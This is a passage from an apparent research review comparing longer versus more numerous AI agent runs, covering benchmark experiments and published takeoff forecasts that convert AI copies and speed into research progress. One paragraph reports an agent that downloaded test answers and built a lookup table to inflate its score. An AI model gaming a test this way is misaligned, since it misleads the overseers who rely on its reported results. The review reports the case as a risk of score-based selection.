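which starts at 0.25 and falls from there. Setting it equal to λ gives ln m = 1/λ − 4. If λ is above 0.25, the elasticity is too low from the start, and the best m is 1.

| λ | Best thinking per copy (m) | Progress at the best m, relative to m = 1 | Progress at m = 400, relative to m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 1.02 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | About 400 | 1.37 | 1.37 |

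The returns to thinking flatten in the same way in every row, but the best amount of thinking varies 400-fold. If copies duplicate one another's work, so that λ is low, it can be better to run far fewer of them and let each think for much longer. However, letting copies think for too long loses more progress than stopping them too early. A company that uses short-lived copies when λ is 0.1 still makes 73% of the progress it could have made, while one that has its copies think 400 times longer when λ is 0.5 makes only 12%.

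In the example of a single problem with a perfect checker, short runs did better because the returns to extra runs were so high at first. While the chance of success is low, doubling the number of runs almost doubles it, as if λ were close to 1, and few research programmes can divide their work that well.

In the model, better decisions multiply the progress of the whole programme, which makes sense if thinking improves the choice of experiments. But if longer thinking only lets each copy do more work of the same kind, it is equivalent to more copies, and q belongs inside the brackets with C/m. Longer thinking then increases progress only while the elasticity of q is above 1. In the example, that elasticity never exceeds 0.25, so short-lived copies are best whatever λ is.

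The model also leaves out delay. If thinking is the only bottleneck in the research, the elasticity again has to be above 1, because thinking twice as long halves the pace. If most of the delay comes from waiting for experiments, the original condition is more accurate.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a related formula to the results of their agents. In it, performance depends on the product of two logarithms:

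log(1 + u·t) × log(1 + w·N)

where t is running time, N is the number of agents, and u and w are constants fitted to the data. For a fixed budget of C = N × t, the best number of agents is √(uC/w). Quadrupling the compute therefore calls for twice as many agents, each running for twice as long. In the model with a constant λ, by contrast, the best m doesn't depend on C, so all the extra compute goes to more copies. The difference arises because their formula makes each additional agent less useful as the number of agents grows.

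Their fitted constants imply that 100 hours of GPU time are best spent running seven agents for about 14 hours each with Gemini 3.0 Pro, but three agents for about 33 hours each with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. Performance levelled off sooner with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so even a curve that flattens early can favour fewer, longer runs. In the formula, performance levels off because the agents are already near the top of the scale, where adding agents helps as little as adding time. The estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro is less secure, since it relies on runs with only one or two agents and borrows w from the older model. The authors also warn that their result applies to their own system, in which agents build on one another's solutions.

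### Starting up and handing over

Each fresh copy has to read about the problem, set up its tools and discover what doesn't work. If a curve flattened from the first second, the optimum under the single-problem formula would be millions of one-second runs, each too short to finish reading the question. A curve measured from complete fresh runs includes this start-up time, but a forecaster who extrapolates the curve to shorter runs may leave it out.

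Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEAR*, measured this loss for agents that write programs to control robots. On the hardest set of tasks, Kimi K3 submitted a program in 68% of its two-hour runs but in only 10% of its 40-minute runs. Across the models tested, one long session was better than three short ones when the short ones would have ended before the model's first success.

In the research model, suppose each copy uses f units of compute to start up before it does any useful thinking. The number of copies is then C/(m + f), and it is worth giving each copy more thinking as long as the elasticity of q is above λ·m/(m + f). A larger f lowers this threshold, which weakens the case for short runs. With λ at 0.5 and f at nine times the smallest useful amount of thinking, the best m rises from 1 to about 5.

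When a copy ends, what it has learnt is also lost unless it has left notes. Suppose each copy works for 4 hours, and its notes preserve half of the progress made so far, measured in hours of unbroken work. The second copy ends at 6 hours' worth of progress, the third at 7, and later copies get closer to 8 but never pass it. If the notes preserve 90%, the limit is 40 hours. To get beyond 64 hours, the notes would have to preserve more than 93.75%. A single long run also loses some information, because an agent has to compress its context as it fills up, but many short runs mean many more hand-overs.

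Direct comparisons on engineering tasks give some support to unbroken runs. *Frontier-Eng* (2026) found that one long chain of attempts did best for a fixed budget. *Infrathon* (2026) found the same for GPT-6 Astra but mixed results for Claude Opus 5.5.

Copies that share what they find can do much better than isolated ones. Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared their eight-agent system with a version in which every agent started each attempt with no knowledge of earlier ones. After 72 hours, the eight agents that shared their solutions reached an average percentile of 76.0, compared with 65.2 for the eight isolated agents and 63.5 for a single agent that could build on its own earlier solutions. The standard errors are about 3.5 points, so the gain from sharing is fairly clear, but the gap between the isolated agents and the single agent could easily be chance.

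Sharing can also spread mistakes. Wang and colleagues let their agents save programs and notes from one task for use on later ones. On the hardest tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 46.9% of the time with no saved material, 42.4% with its own and 60.6% with material saved by another model. Some of the saved material contained false beliefs or unreliable methods, which agents adopted in later runs. This also weakens the case for running many copies, because the formula for repeated runs assumes that each run succeeds or fails independently. Copies that start from the same mistaken notes are likely to fail together, even on a problem that some of them would have solved without the notes.

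## Experiments that compare longer runs with more runs

Tasks differ in how much their problems vary, how reliable the checker is, and how much one run can pass on to the next, so researchers have compared longer runs with more runs directly. They have used mathematics problems that take minutes, programming contests, and engineering tasks that take up to several days.

Some experiments give each set-up the same number of tokens, and others give each the same elapsed time. With equal tokens, ten one-hour runs in parallel cost about as much as one ten-hour run and finish nine hours sooner. With equal elapsed time, ten parallel runs cost ten times as much as one. The choice of basis can change which set-up performs better.

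### Short mathematics problems

In *ParaThinker*, Wen, Su and colleagues (2025) tested two small reasoning models on four sets of competition-style mathematics problems. They compared one long chain of reasoning with eight shorter chains under the same total token limit, and picked an answer from the eight by majority vote. They also trained a version of each model to read all eight chains and write a single answer.

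| Method | Total token limit | Average accuracy, 1.5-billion-parameter model | Average accuracy, 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | 16,000 | 49.2% | 67.4% |
| One chain | 32,000 | 50.9% | 68.8% |
| One chain | 128,000 | 49.8% | 68.9% |
| Eight chains, majority vote | 128,000 | 60.4% | 76.4% |
| Eight chains, merged after training | 128,000 | 63.2% | 77.0% |

Raising a single chain's limit eightfold raised accuracy by less than two points. Using the same allowance for eight chains and a vote raised it by 11 points for the smaller model and 9 for the larger. Merging the chains raised accuracy slightly more than voting, but only after special training. When the researchers pasted eight chains into the original smaller model's context, its accuracy fell to 35.7%.

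However, the experiment equalizes the token limit rather than the number of tokens used. A chain that reaches an answer after 10,000 tokens doesn't use the rest of its limit, so a higher limit may hardly have lengthened most of the chains. The results for single chains could be flat partly because the models stopped early.

In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) made models think longer by replacing their stop markers with the word "Wait". On grade-school mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 82.2% with an average of 385 thinking tokens and 87.3% with 1,100, but only 70.3% with about 16,000. Splitting about 16,000 tokens among independent chains and taking a majority vote raised accuracy about 10 points above the initial 82.2%. The two larger models tested, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, also became less accurate when their thinking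 was extended too far.

The model's answers became much more varied as it went on, and Ghosal and colleagues think this explains both the early gain and the later loss. A little variation gives a model stuck on a wrong answer some chance of finding the right one, but too much makes it abandon right answers. The experiment mostly shows what happens when a model has to continue after it would have stopped, and is weaker evidence about problems that need 16,000 tokens of work.

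Early mistakes can also make a long chain less likely to reach the right answer. Wen and colleagues took the openings of chains that had ended in wrong answers and had the same model continue from them. The model recovered less often when it was given longer openings, up to 1,600 tokens. Starting a fresh copy avoids carrying over these mistakes, though it also discards anything the earlier copy learnt.

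Chains can also be too short. The next table shows the smaller model's accuracy on the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 competition. The single-chain column comes from the original model, and the other columns come from the version trained to merge chains.

| Total token limit | One chain | Two chains | Four chains | Eight chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 23.5% | 27.1% | 18.1% | 7.9% |
| 16,000 | 26.1% | 29.2% | 30.2% | 22.3% |
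| 32,000 | 28.3% | 34.8% | 38.1% | 35.0% |
| 64,000 | 27.1% | 35.8% | 43.3% | 41.5% |
| 128,000 | 27.4% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 48.1% |

With a total budget of 8,000 tokens, two chains of up to 4,000 tokens each work best, and eight chains of 1,000 do far worse than a single chain. With 128,000 tokens, the best split is eight chains of up to 16,000 each. Extra tokens are therefore best used for both more chains and longer ones.

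Parallel chains also save a lot of time. On one chip running nothing else, eight chains took only about 7% longer than one chain of the same length, because most of the time goes to moving the model's parameters through memory, and the chip can use them for several chains at once. A company whose chips are already serving many users would save less, since those users' requests already share the memory traffic.

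Voting works much less well when a model has to carry out many steps in order without a mistake. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that voting among parallel answers could not match sequential reasoning on long tasks of this kind. For example, if a task has 200 steps and a model gets each one right 98% of the time, only 1.8% of its attempts are correct. Ten attempts include a correct one about 16% of the time, and a vote would rarely pick it out. But if the model uses twice as many tokens to check every step, and catches 90% of its mistakes, a single attempt succeeds 67% of the time.

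### Programming contests

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, compared longer runs with more runs on 456 hard programming-contest problems, using equal numbers of tokens. They trained a 36-billion-parameter model to write a program, check it for errors and revise it. In the parallel version, the model writes several programs independently. In the sequential version, it writes one and revises it up to 15 times. In both versions, the model checks each program eight times, and the system submits the program that passes the most checks, without using the contest's own tests to choose.

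| Method | Tokens per problem | Share of problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 60,000 | 0.34 |
| Several independent programs | 160,000 | 0.45 |
| One program, revised | 160,000 | 0.49 |
| One program, revised until gains stop | 500,000 | 0.55 |
| 16 programs, each with up to 16 rounds | 7.6 million | 0.61 |

All these figures are approximate. Revision did better than independent attempts at every budget where both were tested. When a program fails a check, the model can use the result to identify a possible fault and fix it in the next attempt, while an independent attempt may repeat the fault.

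Part of the gap comes from the difficulty of choosing among independent programs. In a separate test with an earlier version of the model, at least one of eight programs was correct for 54% of problems, but the system picked a correct one for only 48%. That fell to 43% when it checked each program once instead of eight times. A more reliable checker would therefore narrow the gap between parallel and sequential work, and might close it.

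After the gains from revising one program levelled off, adding more programs helped again. Revising sixteen programs in parallel raised the share of problems solved from 0.55 to 0.61, but used about 15 times as many tokens. Zhang and colleagues attribute this improvement to the parallel attempts exploring different strategies, which repeated revision of one program tends not to do. So on these problems, revising one program gave the largest gains per token, and adding more programs made sense only after those gains levelled off.

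In the sequential version, each revision is a new generation that sees the problem, the previous program and one criticism of it. This is close to a relay of short-lived copies, each passing a small amount of information to the next, rather than one long-lived copy. Keeping each context short also saves computation, because in a standard model each new token takes more computation to produce as the context grows.

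The rounds of a relay have to run one after another. At 100 tokens a second, writing the first program takes about 10 minutes, and checking it takes about two more if the eight checks run at once. Sixteen independent programs written in parallel would be ready in about 12 minutes, but a problem that needed all 16 rounds would take about three hours if every round were as long as the first. A forecast that assumes short-lived copies can all run at once doesn't apply to copies that work in relay.

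Training also affects where the curve levels off. The model in the table practised writing, checking and revising together. A second version learnt to write and check separately, and it solved a larger share of problems with a single program (0.38 against 0.34). The model in the table caught up at about 2 million tokens and ended slightly ahead (0.61 against 0.60). A third version practised the whole process with a different training method and reached only 0.51 at the largest budget tested, so someone who measured only that version would have underestimated the ceiling.

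### Days of work on machine-learning competitions

Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared one agent with eight, holding GPU-hours equal. Each agent had its own GPU, so eight agents used 24 GPU-hours in 3 hours, while one agent took a day. At 24 GPU-hours, the eight agents' percentile rank among human entrants was 3.1 points higher than the single agent's. At 144 GPU-hours, which took the eight agents 18 hours and the single agent six days, the lead was 7.5 points. The standard errors on each system's results are about 3.5 to 4 points, so the early lead could be chance, and the evidence for the later one is only moderately strong.

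These eight agents shared their solutions. The eight isolated agents described in the previous section levelled off after about nine hours, so splitting the work among them saved time but didn't lead to a better result than a single agent could reach. METR's RE-Bench runs were also handicapped by not sharing solutions.

Adding more agents also eventually stopped helping. After 72 hours, four agents that shared solutions reached an average percentile of 76.5 and eight reached 76.0, even though the eight used twice as many GPU-hours.

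This matters for the researchers' formula from the previous section. They convert its product of two logarithms into a percentile with

P = 100 · g/(g + 1)

where g is the product multiplied by a constant. As g grows, P approaches 100. The formula therefore assumes that enough time, or enough agents, will eventually beat every human entrant. It can't show whether a lone agent has a lower ceiling than a team, because it gives both the same ceiling from the start.

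With base-10 logarithms, which match the reported results, the formula gives about 74 for four agents after 72 hours and 78 for eight. The measured difference was roughly zero, but the standard errors are too large to rule out a gain of 4. The formula also implies that a single agent would need about two and a half years to match what eight agents achieved in three days. The fit uses only three days of data, so it is weak evidence about what an agent would do in its third year.

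The agents in this system also work in relay, with each agent that improves a solution receiving that solution, its score and its logs. In a competition to predict the magnetic properties of molecules, one agent added an extra training target, and the score fell. The next agent noticed that training had used only 15 minutes of a possible nine hours and that the model was still improving. It trained a larger model for longer, and the result would have won a bronze medal. A later run combined this solution with a faster way of preparing the data, and the work eventually reached gold. A system that discarded every change that lowered the score would have lost the extra training target.

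Choosing by score also has risks. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran their system on 20 tasks from recent research, and it beat the best recorded result on 11. They inspected the code and had concerns about five of those 11. In one case, an agent had downloaded the test answers and built a lookup table from them. A company that runs more copies and keeps the highest score gives this kind of shortcut more chances to appear and be selected.

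### Teams that share a forum

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 8,000 agent runs, totalling about 95,000 agent-hours. The 12 tasks include speeding up programs for GPUs, completing formal proofs and finding the source of groundwater pollution. In most runs, agents using Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, worked for 12 hours each. An automatic scorer picked the best result.

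In three conditions, the same number of agents worked alone, in teams of ten, or in one large team. Teammates could post notes and read one another's on a shared forum, but nobody assigned them work. All the agents ran for the same time, so the comparison holds agent-hours and elapsed time equal, though it doesn't hold tokens exactly equal.

| Task | Best of 100 separate agents | Best of ten teams of ten |
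|---|---|---|
| Completing a formal proof | 19.0 | 54.8 |
| Finding a pollution source | 89.3 | 109.0 |
| Classifying items in a network | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Placing advertisements | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| Speeding up one step of a language model | 2.36 | 2.16 |

(Each row has its own scale, and higher is better.)

Teams of ten agents beat separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. On the last task in the table, almost every attempt failed, so teammates had little to share. Increasing the number of separate agents from 50 to 100 also helped little, since 50 already achieved 81% to 100% of the improvement that 100 did.

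The formal proof task consists of many missing proofs, and the score is the share completed. If two separate agents prove different lemmas, the scorer keeps only the better agent's file, whereas teammates can copy each other's proofs and keep both. A company could merge the separate agents' proofs afterwards, so by counting only the best run, the table probably exaggerates the advantage of teamwork on work that divides this easily.

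Wang and colleagues explain the general pattern with a formula for the expected best score from N independent runs:

expected best = μ + σ · a_N

Here μ is the average score of a run, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and a_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. a_N is 1.54 for 10 draws, 1.87 for 20, 2.51 for 100 and 2.75 for 200, so doubling the number of runs adds less as N grows.

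On the network-classification task, a single agent scores 52.1 on average with a standard deviation of 11.8. The expected best of 100 agents is then 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51, or about 82. A team of ten averages 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the expected best of ten teams is about 92. The teams' expected best is higher despite 90 fewer draws because their average is much higher. The measured values were 81.5 for the agents and 95.1 for the teams. The formula predicted the winner on 9 of the 12 tasks. It does poorly when many runs fail completely or when scores bunch up below a limit.

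The same formula can compare longer runs with more runs when results have scores, much as the splitting rule does when results are success or failure. With 120 agent-hours, a company could run 20 agents for 6 hours or 10 agents for 12. To make up for there being fewer of them, the 12-hour runs must score about a third of a standard deviation higher on average, or about 3.5 points on the network task. The shorter runs did better, because the average rose only from 52.0 to 52.7 in the second six hours.

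This is the study's only test of longer runs, and it covers one task. The six-hour scores also come from agents that had 12 hours to work, and those agents might have behaved differently with a shorter deadline. At six hours, a team of two scored no higher on average than the better of two separate agents (57.4 against 57.6), so a pair's advantage over one 12-hour agent came mostly from having two attempts.

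On the four tasks where the researchers tried larger teams, average scores were lower for teams of 100 agents than for teams of 64. The best of ten teams of ten scored 8% to 30% higher than one team of 100, and on two tasks the team of 100 scored below the best of 100 separate agents. Copying may be part of the reason. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes, which spreads a good idea quickly but leaves fewer agents looking for a different one. The evidence for the largest teams is thin because they had only one or two runs per task. Their forum also showed only the newest 100 titles and any unread posts. A team of 100 needs all its hardware at once, which on one GPU task meant 140 GPUs for 12 hours.

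DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a stronger model, gained less from teamwork. Its teams tied with separate agents on three of eight tasks and did slightly worse on the formal proof. The researchers also compared Qwen teams with GPT-5.6 Sol at equal cost. On the formal proof, eight Qwen teams cost as much as five GPT-5.6 Sol agents and scored 52.0, while the GPT-5.6 Sol agents scored 47.9. The Qwen teams won four of the eight tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores varied little from run to run, so extra runs added little. But the researchers priced Qwen by the GPU time it used and GPT-5.6 Sol by OpenAI's token prices. If those prices include a profit, the comparison favours Qwen.

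### Managers and specialised roles

In the same study, managed teams, in which one agent assigned the work, did worse than both forum teams and separate agents on three tasks at every budget. Workers had to wait for the manager and could learn of one another's findings only through it. On the pollution task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while an average forum team scored 76.5.

*AREAL-RSI* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with a leader that advises agents without dividing up the task. Every agent works on the whole problem, but the leader gives each one a different research approach and passes useful findings between them, along with the conditions under which an agent tested those findings. If an agent raises an unsolved problem, the leader can bring in only one other agent to help, so that the whole team doesn't chase the same uncertain explanation.

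One experiment compared three versions of a four-agent team on GPU programming tasks: independent agents, agents that shared findings, and agents that shared findings and had specialised roles. With GPT-6 Astra, sharing findings alone led to faster programs than independent work on all four tasks. With the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna, agents produced working programs on only three tasks. Sharing alone helped on one of these and hurt on the other two, making one program 31% slower. Adding roles gave the fastest program in all seven cases, with running times 2% to 28% lower than those of the independent agents' programs.

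This suggests that sharing works better when agents don't all pursue the same idea, but the evidence is weak. Zhou and colleagues didn't match the total compute and have no repeated runs to show how much results vary by chance. Their full system also did better than a single agent on all six measures with both models. But on the GPU and AI research tasks, each agent in the system had as much time as the single agent, so the comparison doesn't show that a team makes better use of the same resources.

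### Which features of a task decide the result

These experiments don't contradict one another as much as they seem to, because their tasks reward different things.

| Feature of the task | What it favours | Example in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| An early mistake is hard to notice from inside a run | Fresh starts | Finding an approach to a proof |
| Each step depends on the one before | A single line of work | Carrying out a long calculation |
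| A failed attempt reveals what went wrong | Successive runs that hand over results | Repairing a faulty program |
| A cheap score reliably identifies the best result | Many runs, keeping the best | Speeding up a GPU program |
| Partial results add up | Copies that share what they find | Proving many separate lemmas |

Most research has several of these features. An agent developing a new training method may benefit from fresh starts while it looks for an idea, and then need a long series of experiments to make the idea work. The same ratio of thinking time to copies is unlikely to suit both stages.

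The best balance between more runs and longer runs also depends on the budget. In the mathematics experiment, the best plan used both more chains and longer ones as the budget grew. In the formula of Hambardzumyan and colleagues, the best number of agents and the best running time also both grow with the budget, although the formula's form guarantees this. In Wang and colleagues' study, a larger budget either increased the best team size or left it unchanged, depending on the task. Even if ten short runs beat one long run today, it doesn't follow that a company with a thousand times as much compute would run ten thousand short ones.

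None of these experiments measures months of research. The longest single line of work lasted six days. A hundred agents working for 12 hours put in 1,200 agent-hours, which is seven and a half months of a person's working time at 160 hours a month. But they do all that work within half a day, so no agent can use a result that takes a week to arrive. The competition percentiles compare the agents with people, but they can't be converted into human-equivalent time without knowing how many hours those people worked.

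Nearly all the tasks can also be scored automatically within minutes or hours, so both long and short runs get many chances to learn from their results. In a project where each experiment takes a week, a hundred copies could propose a hundred experiments on the first day, but they would have to do so before seeing any results.

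## How published forecasts turn copies and speed into progress

Suppose an AI company multiplies its research labour by 900, λ is 0.5, and experiments take no time. If the company runs 900 copies for every human researcher it had, all at human speed, research goes 30 times faster (√900). If it runs 30 copies per researcher, each at 30 times human speed, research goes about 164 times faster (√30 × 30). If it runs one copy per researcher at 900 times human speed, research goes 900 times faster.

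In general, n copies at s times human speed multiply the pace by

n^λ × s

With λ at 0.5, one copy that works 30 times faster than a person therefore does as much as 900 copies at human speed. In the middle case, the pace is 164. If AI needs 30 times as much thought to match a person, the pace falls to 5.5 if that makes the copies 30 times slower, but only to 30 if it reduces their number by a factor of 30.

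Published forecasts give speed-ups much smaller than 164 for AI of roughly human ability, because experiments take time and compute. The forecasts differ in what they count as one unit of AI labour and in how they combine copies with speed. None has a separate parameter for the gain from longer thinking.

### Agents defined by their results

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), part of the AI 2027 scenario, estimates how long it would take to get from AI that can do all the coding in AI research to artificial superintelligence, which is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. For each stage, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess how many years human researchers would need without AI help or extra training compute, then divide by a progress multiplier that rises as the AI improves.

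| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only years to the next milestone | Forecast years to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 (with a 15% chance of 0) | 0.3 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 | 0.3 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 | 0.16 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | – |

(The years are medians.)

With the multiplier fixed at 25, 19 years of human research would take about nine months. But the multiplier rises to 250 along the way. If it rises by a constant percentage for each unit of progress, the time is

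(19/25) × (1 − 25/250) / ln(250/25) ≈ 0.3 years

or less than four months.

The unit of AI labour in this forecast is an agent. To reach the superhuman researcher milestone, a company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, using 5% of its compute. Each agent must finish research tasks in a thirtieth of the time the best human researcher would need, not counting time spent waiting for experiments. An agent can consist of several copies of a model, and it doesn't have to think 30 times as fast as a person as long as it finishes in that time. Because the definition includes thinking time, an AI that needs a huge number of tokens for each task doesn't reach the milestone until the company can generate them quickly enough with that 5% of its compute.

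Kokotajlo and Lifland's numbers imply an exchange rate between tokens and expert time. They expect the company to run 200,000 copies at about 400 tokens a second each, and count these as 50,000 agents working at 30 times human speed. Each agent uses 1,600 tokens a second, or about 53 for every second of an expert's work. An eight-hour day comes to about 1.5 million tokens, which is within the range of 800,000 to 8 million that Epoch AI's method gives for software tasks. However, this rate is the same for an hour's work as for a month's, and the evidence on flattening curves suggests that it should vary with the length of the task.

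The multiplier of 25 comes mainly from two estimates. One starts with every researcher sped up 30 times, which leaves each with a thirtieth of the compute per hour of their own time. From informal polls, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that cutting compute tenfold would slow a researcher to 40% of the normal pace, and they extrapolate to 22% for a thirtyfold cut. Multiplying 30 by 0.22 gives a speed-up of about 7. (Their formula gives 26%, which would make the speed-up nearly 8.) Lifland would raise the 7 to about 10 because AI doesn't need sleep, but Kokotajlo would keep it at 7.

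Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 3, with a range of 1.5 to 6. Making all of them as good as the company's best multiplies it by another 2.5, and a discount because they all think alike roughly halves the result, for an overall factor of 26. Copies and speed together contribute a factor of 21, compared with 164 in the calculation without experiments.

The factor of 3 is the closest this forecast comes to estimating the value of more thought. Kokotajlo and Lifland arrived at it by brainstorming what the extra researchers could do, such as putting 30 times more thought into the design of each experiment or watching experiments run and stopping them early. They don't estimate the effects of these two uses separately.

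The other estimate, based on interviews with AI researchers, is 24. Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that it agreed so well with the first, but the two aren't independent, because both include the same factor of 2.5. That factor comes from asking eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much difference the best researchers make. A third method, which multiplies a list of separate gains, gave 417, which they dismissed as too high.

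The rise from 25 to 250 comes from better research taste, not from copies or speed. In the same survey, the median answer was that replacing median researchers with the best would speed up research 3.25 times through better taste alone. The superintelligent researcher is two steps of that size above the best human, which gives a factor of 3.25², or about 10. Multiplying the 250 by roughly 8 then gives the 2,000. An error in the 25 therefore carries through to both later multipliers, but token costs cannot justify the factors of 10 and 8.

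### Coding labour, experiments and taste

In December 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues replaced this forecast with the AI Futures Model, which simulates the research process in more detail. It measures AI labour relative to the labour of human coders. For each coding task, it multiplies the compute assigned to the task by the AI's efficiency at it, then adds the result to the human labour. The efficiency is zero until the AI can do the task, then rises as the AI improves.

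The model then combines the tasks, allowing plentiful labour on one to make up only slightly for scarce labour on another. If AI does half the tasks with effectively unlimited labour, the human coders can all move to the other half, which doubles the labour there. With the model's default setting, total coding labour rises by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. Raising this to the power λ, which is about 0.5, makes coding 1.7 times faster. For the start of 2026, the modellers' median estimate was that AI help was equivalent to having 1.8 times as many software engineers (their website at first showed 1.6), which makes coding about 1.3 times faster.

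The model has no separate variable for serial speed. Because it takes the square root of the number of coders, a forecaster has to count an AI coder that works 30 times faster than a person as 900 coders to get a speed-up of 30. Counting it as 30 coders gives a speed-up of only about 5.5.

Faster coding has less effect on research as a whole, because experiments need compute too. The model combines the two as

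X = (a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where X is the rate at which the company gets through experiments, L is coding labour after the square root, K is experiment compute raised to the power 0.65, and a sets their relative weight. The median value of ρ is about −0.155. When ρ is negative, a shortage of one input limits how much the other can achieve. The modellers are very unsure where that limit is. Their 90% interval for the speed-up from unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201.

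Finally, the model multiplies X by research taste to get the research input in the law of motion. It assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher, and that AI taste improves by a fixed number of standard deviations with each doubling of effective compute. (Effective compute is the training compute that today's methods would need to produce an equally capable model.) Extending the human pattern to nine standard deviations above the median would give an AI about 45 times the median researcher's taste. The model includes limits that eventually slow this rise, but nobody has evidence about how experiment selection improves so far beyond the human range. In TasteVal, the best AI model needed slightly less than half the chip time that the best human experts needed.

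The length of takeoff in the model is most sensitive to how quickly taste improves with effective compute. Several other assumptions could also stretch the time from full coding automation to superintelligence beyond six and a half years, including how much a tenfold cut in experiment compute would slow research, how good the first automated coder's taste is, and how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research. λ is not one of these assumptions, because once coding is plentiful, experiment compute limits progress and most further gains come from taste.

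With Lifland's parameters, there is a 38% chance that improving taste alone would make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. In his median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, whereas in the AI 2027 forecast each took about 30% less time. In the median simulation, it takes five years to go from full coding automation to superintelligence. Lifland's own median is two years and Kokotajlo's is one and a half, because they think the model leaves out factors that would speed up takeoff, such as the ability of a company with abundant AI labour to switch to research that needs less compute.

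Kokotajlo has also written that he wants better information on how much AI performance improves with more time on a task, and how that compares with people's improvement. He thinks this information could shift his forecast a lot in either direction. The model doesn't directly represent how AI performance improves with time, so he would have to translate that into the AI's coding efficiency or taste.

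### Counting everything as copies

Forethought's model is simpler. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times faster. To estimate the immediate speed-up, they raise the number of copies to the power λ, which they set at 0.6, and multiply by speed. They then take the square root of the result because they assume that thinking and experiment compute contribute equally to progress. The extra copies speed up research by a factor of 2.8 and the faster thinking by a factor of 5.5, which multiply to 15. The table applies the same exponents to the other two ways of arranging the labour.

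| AI labour replacing each researcher | Speed-up with no experiments, λ = 0.5 | Speed-up with Davidson and Houlden's exponents |
|---|---|---|
| 900 copies at human speed | 30 | 7.7 |
| 30 copies at 30 times human speed | 164 | 15 |
| 1 copy at 900 times human speed | 900 | 30 |

Allowing for experiments narrows the gap between the best and worst arrangements from a factor of 30 to about 4. A forecaster who confuses copies with speed therefore makes a smaller but still large mistake in this model.

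Davidson and Houlden compare the 15 with other estimates, most of them between 10 and 28. They settle on a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. They err on the low side partly because weaker AI systems will already have made the easiest improvements by then.

After the initial speed-up, speed disappears from the model as a separate quantity. Davidson and Houlden count any software improvement as a doubling if it is as useful as running twice as many copies. Each doubling then takes

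2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the last. Here p is how many times the pace doubles when the number of copies doubles, and its median is 0.3. The other parameter, r, is how many times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. At the median of 1.2, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before. Software had been doubling about every three months, so the first doubling with a speed-up of 8 would take about 11 days. The model also lowers r as software nears its limits, which eventually brings the acceleration to an end.

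The model measures a more intelligent AI by the number of less intelligent ones that could replace it. In Davidson's example, an increase of one standard deviation in researchers' ability makes progress 1.5 times faster, and the company would need 3 times as many researchers to get the same effect. The model therefore counts the improvement as a tripling of copies. An increase of two standard deviations counts as 9 times the copies and makes progress 2.25 times faster, and an increase of six counts as 729 times the copies and makes progress about 11 times faster.

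Davidson knows that 729 ordinary researchers couldn't do what one genius does, and that adding researchers would stop helping long before there were that many. The model leaves out both problems, and he hopes that they roughly cancel out. The arithmetic works if each further standard deviation of ability keeps making progress 1.5 times faster, but data on human researchers can't establish that this holds for AI well above the human range.

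The size of the conversion is also uncertain. Davidson calculated from his median parameters that a tenfold rise in effective training compute makes research go 4 times faster. When he combined AI 2027's survey with an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt of how much compute separates a better expert from a worse one, he got a speedup of only 2.2 times. He concluded that he might have given too much weight to ability.

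Davidson and Houlden count methods that let a model reason for longer, such as those behind OpenAI's o1, as software. They raise their estimate of r by a factor of about 1.45 to account for all the improvements developers make after pre-training, including these methods. That adjustment reflects the benefit of longer thinking but doesn't separate out the extra compute it uses. If a new reasoning method improves decisions but cuts the number of copies tenfold, a forecaster has to work out the net gain before entering it in the forecasting model.

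Davidson and Houlden's overall forecast is less dramatic than AI 2027's. They give about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, from compute and software together. By a rough calculation, their model gives about a 20% chance of a faster takeoff than AI 2027's median.

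### A model with no count of AI workers

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which Thomas Kwa published in February 2026, has eight. It predicts when AI will automate research and leaves out superhuman taste, so it isn't a full takeoff forecast. Its central equation is

Ṡ = (L/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

where S is software efficiency, L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute.

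Kwa assumes that once AI can do a task, that task never holds up research again, so people concentrate on the remaining tasks. If AI does half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people, and if it does 99%, each gets a hundred times as many. The model needs no conversion from tokens to researchers, because an AI has the same effect whether it needs a thousand tokens for a task or a million.

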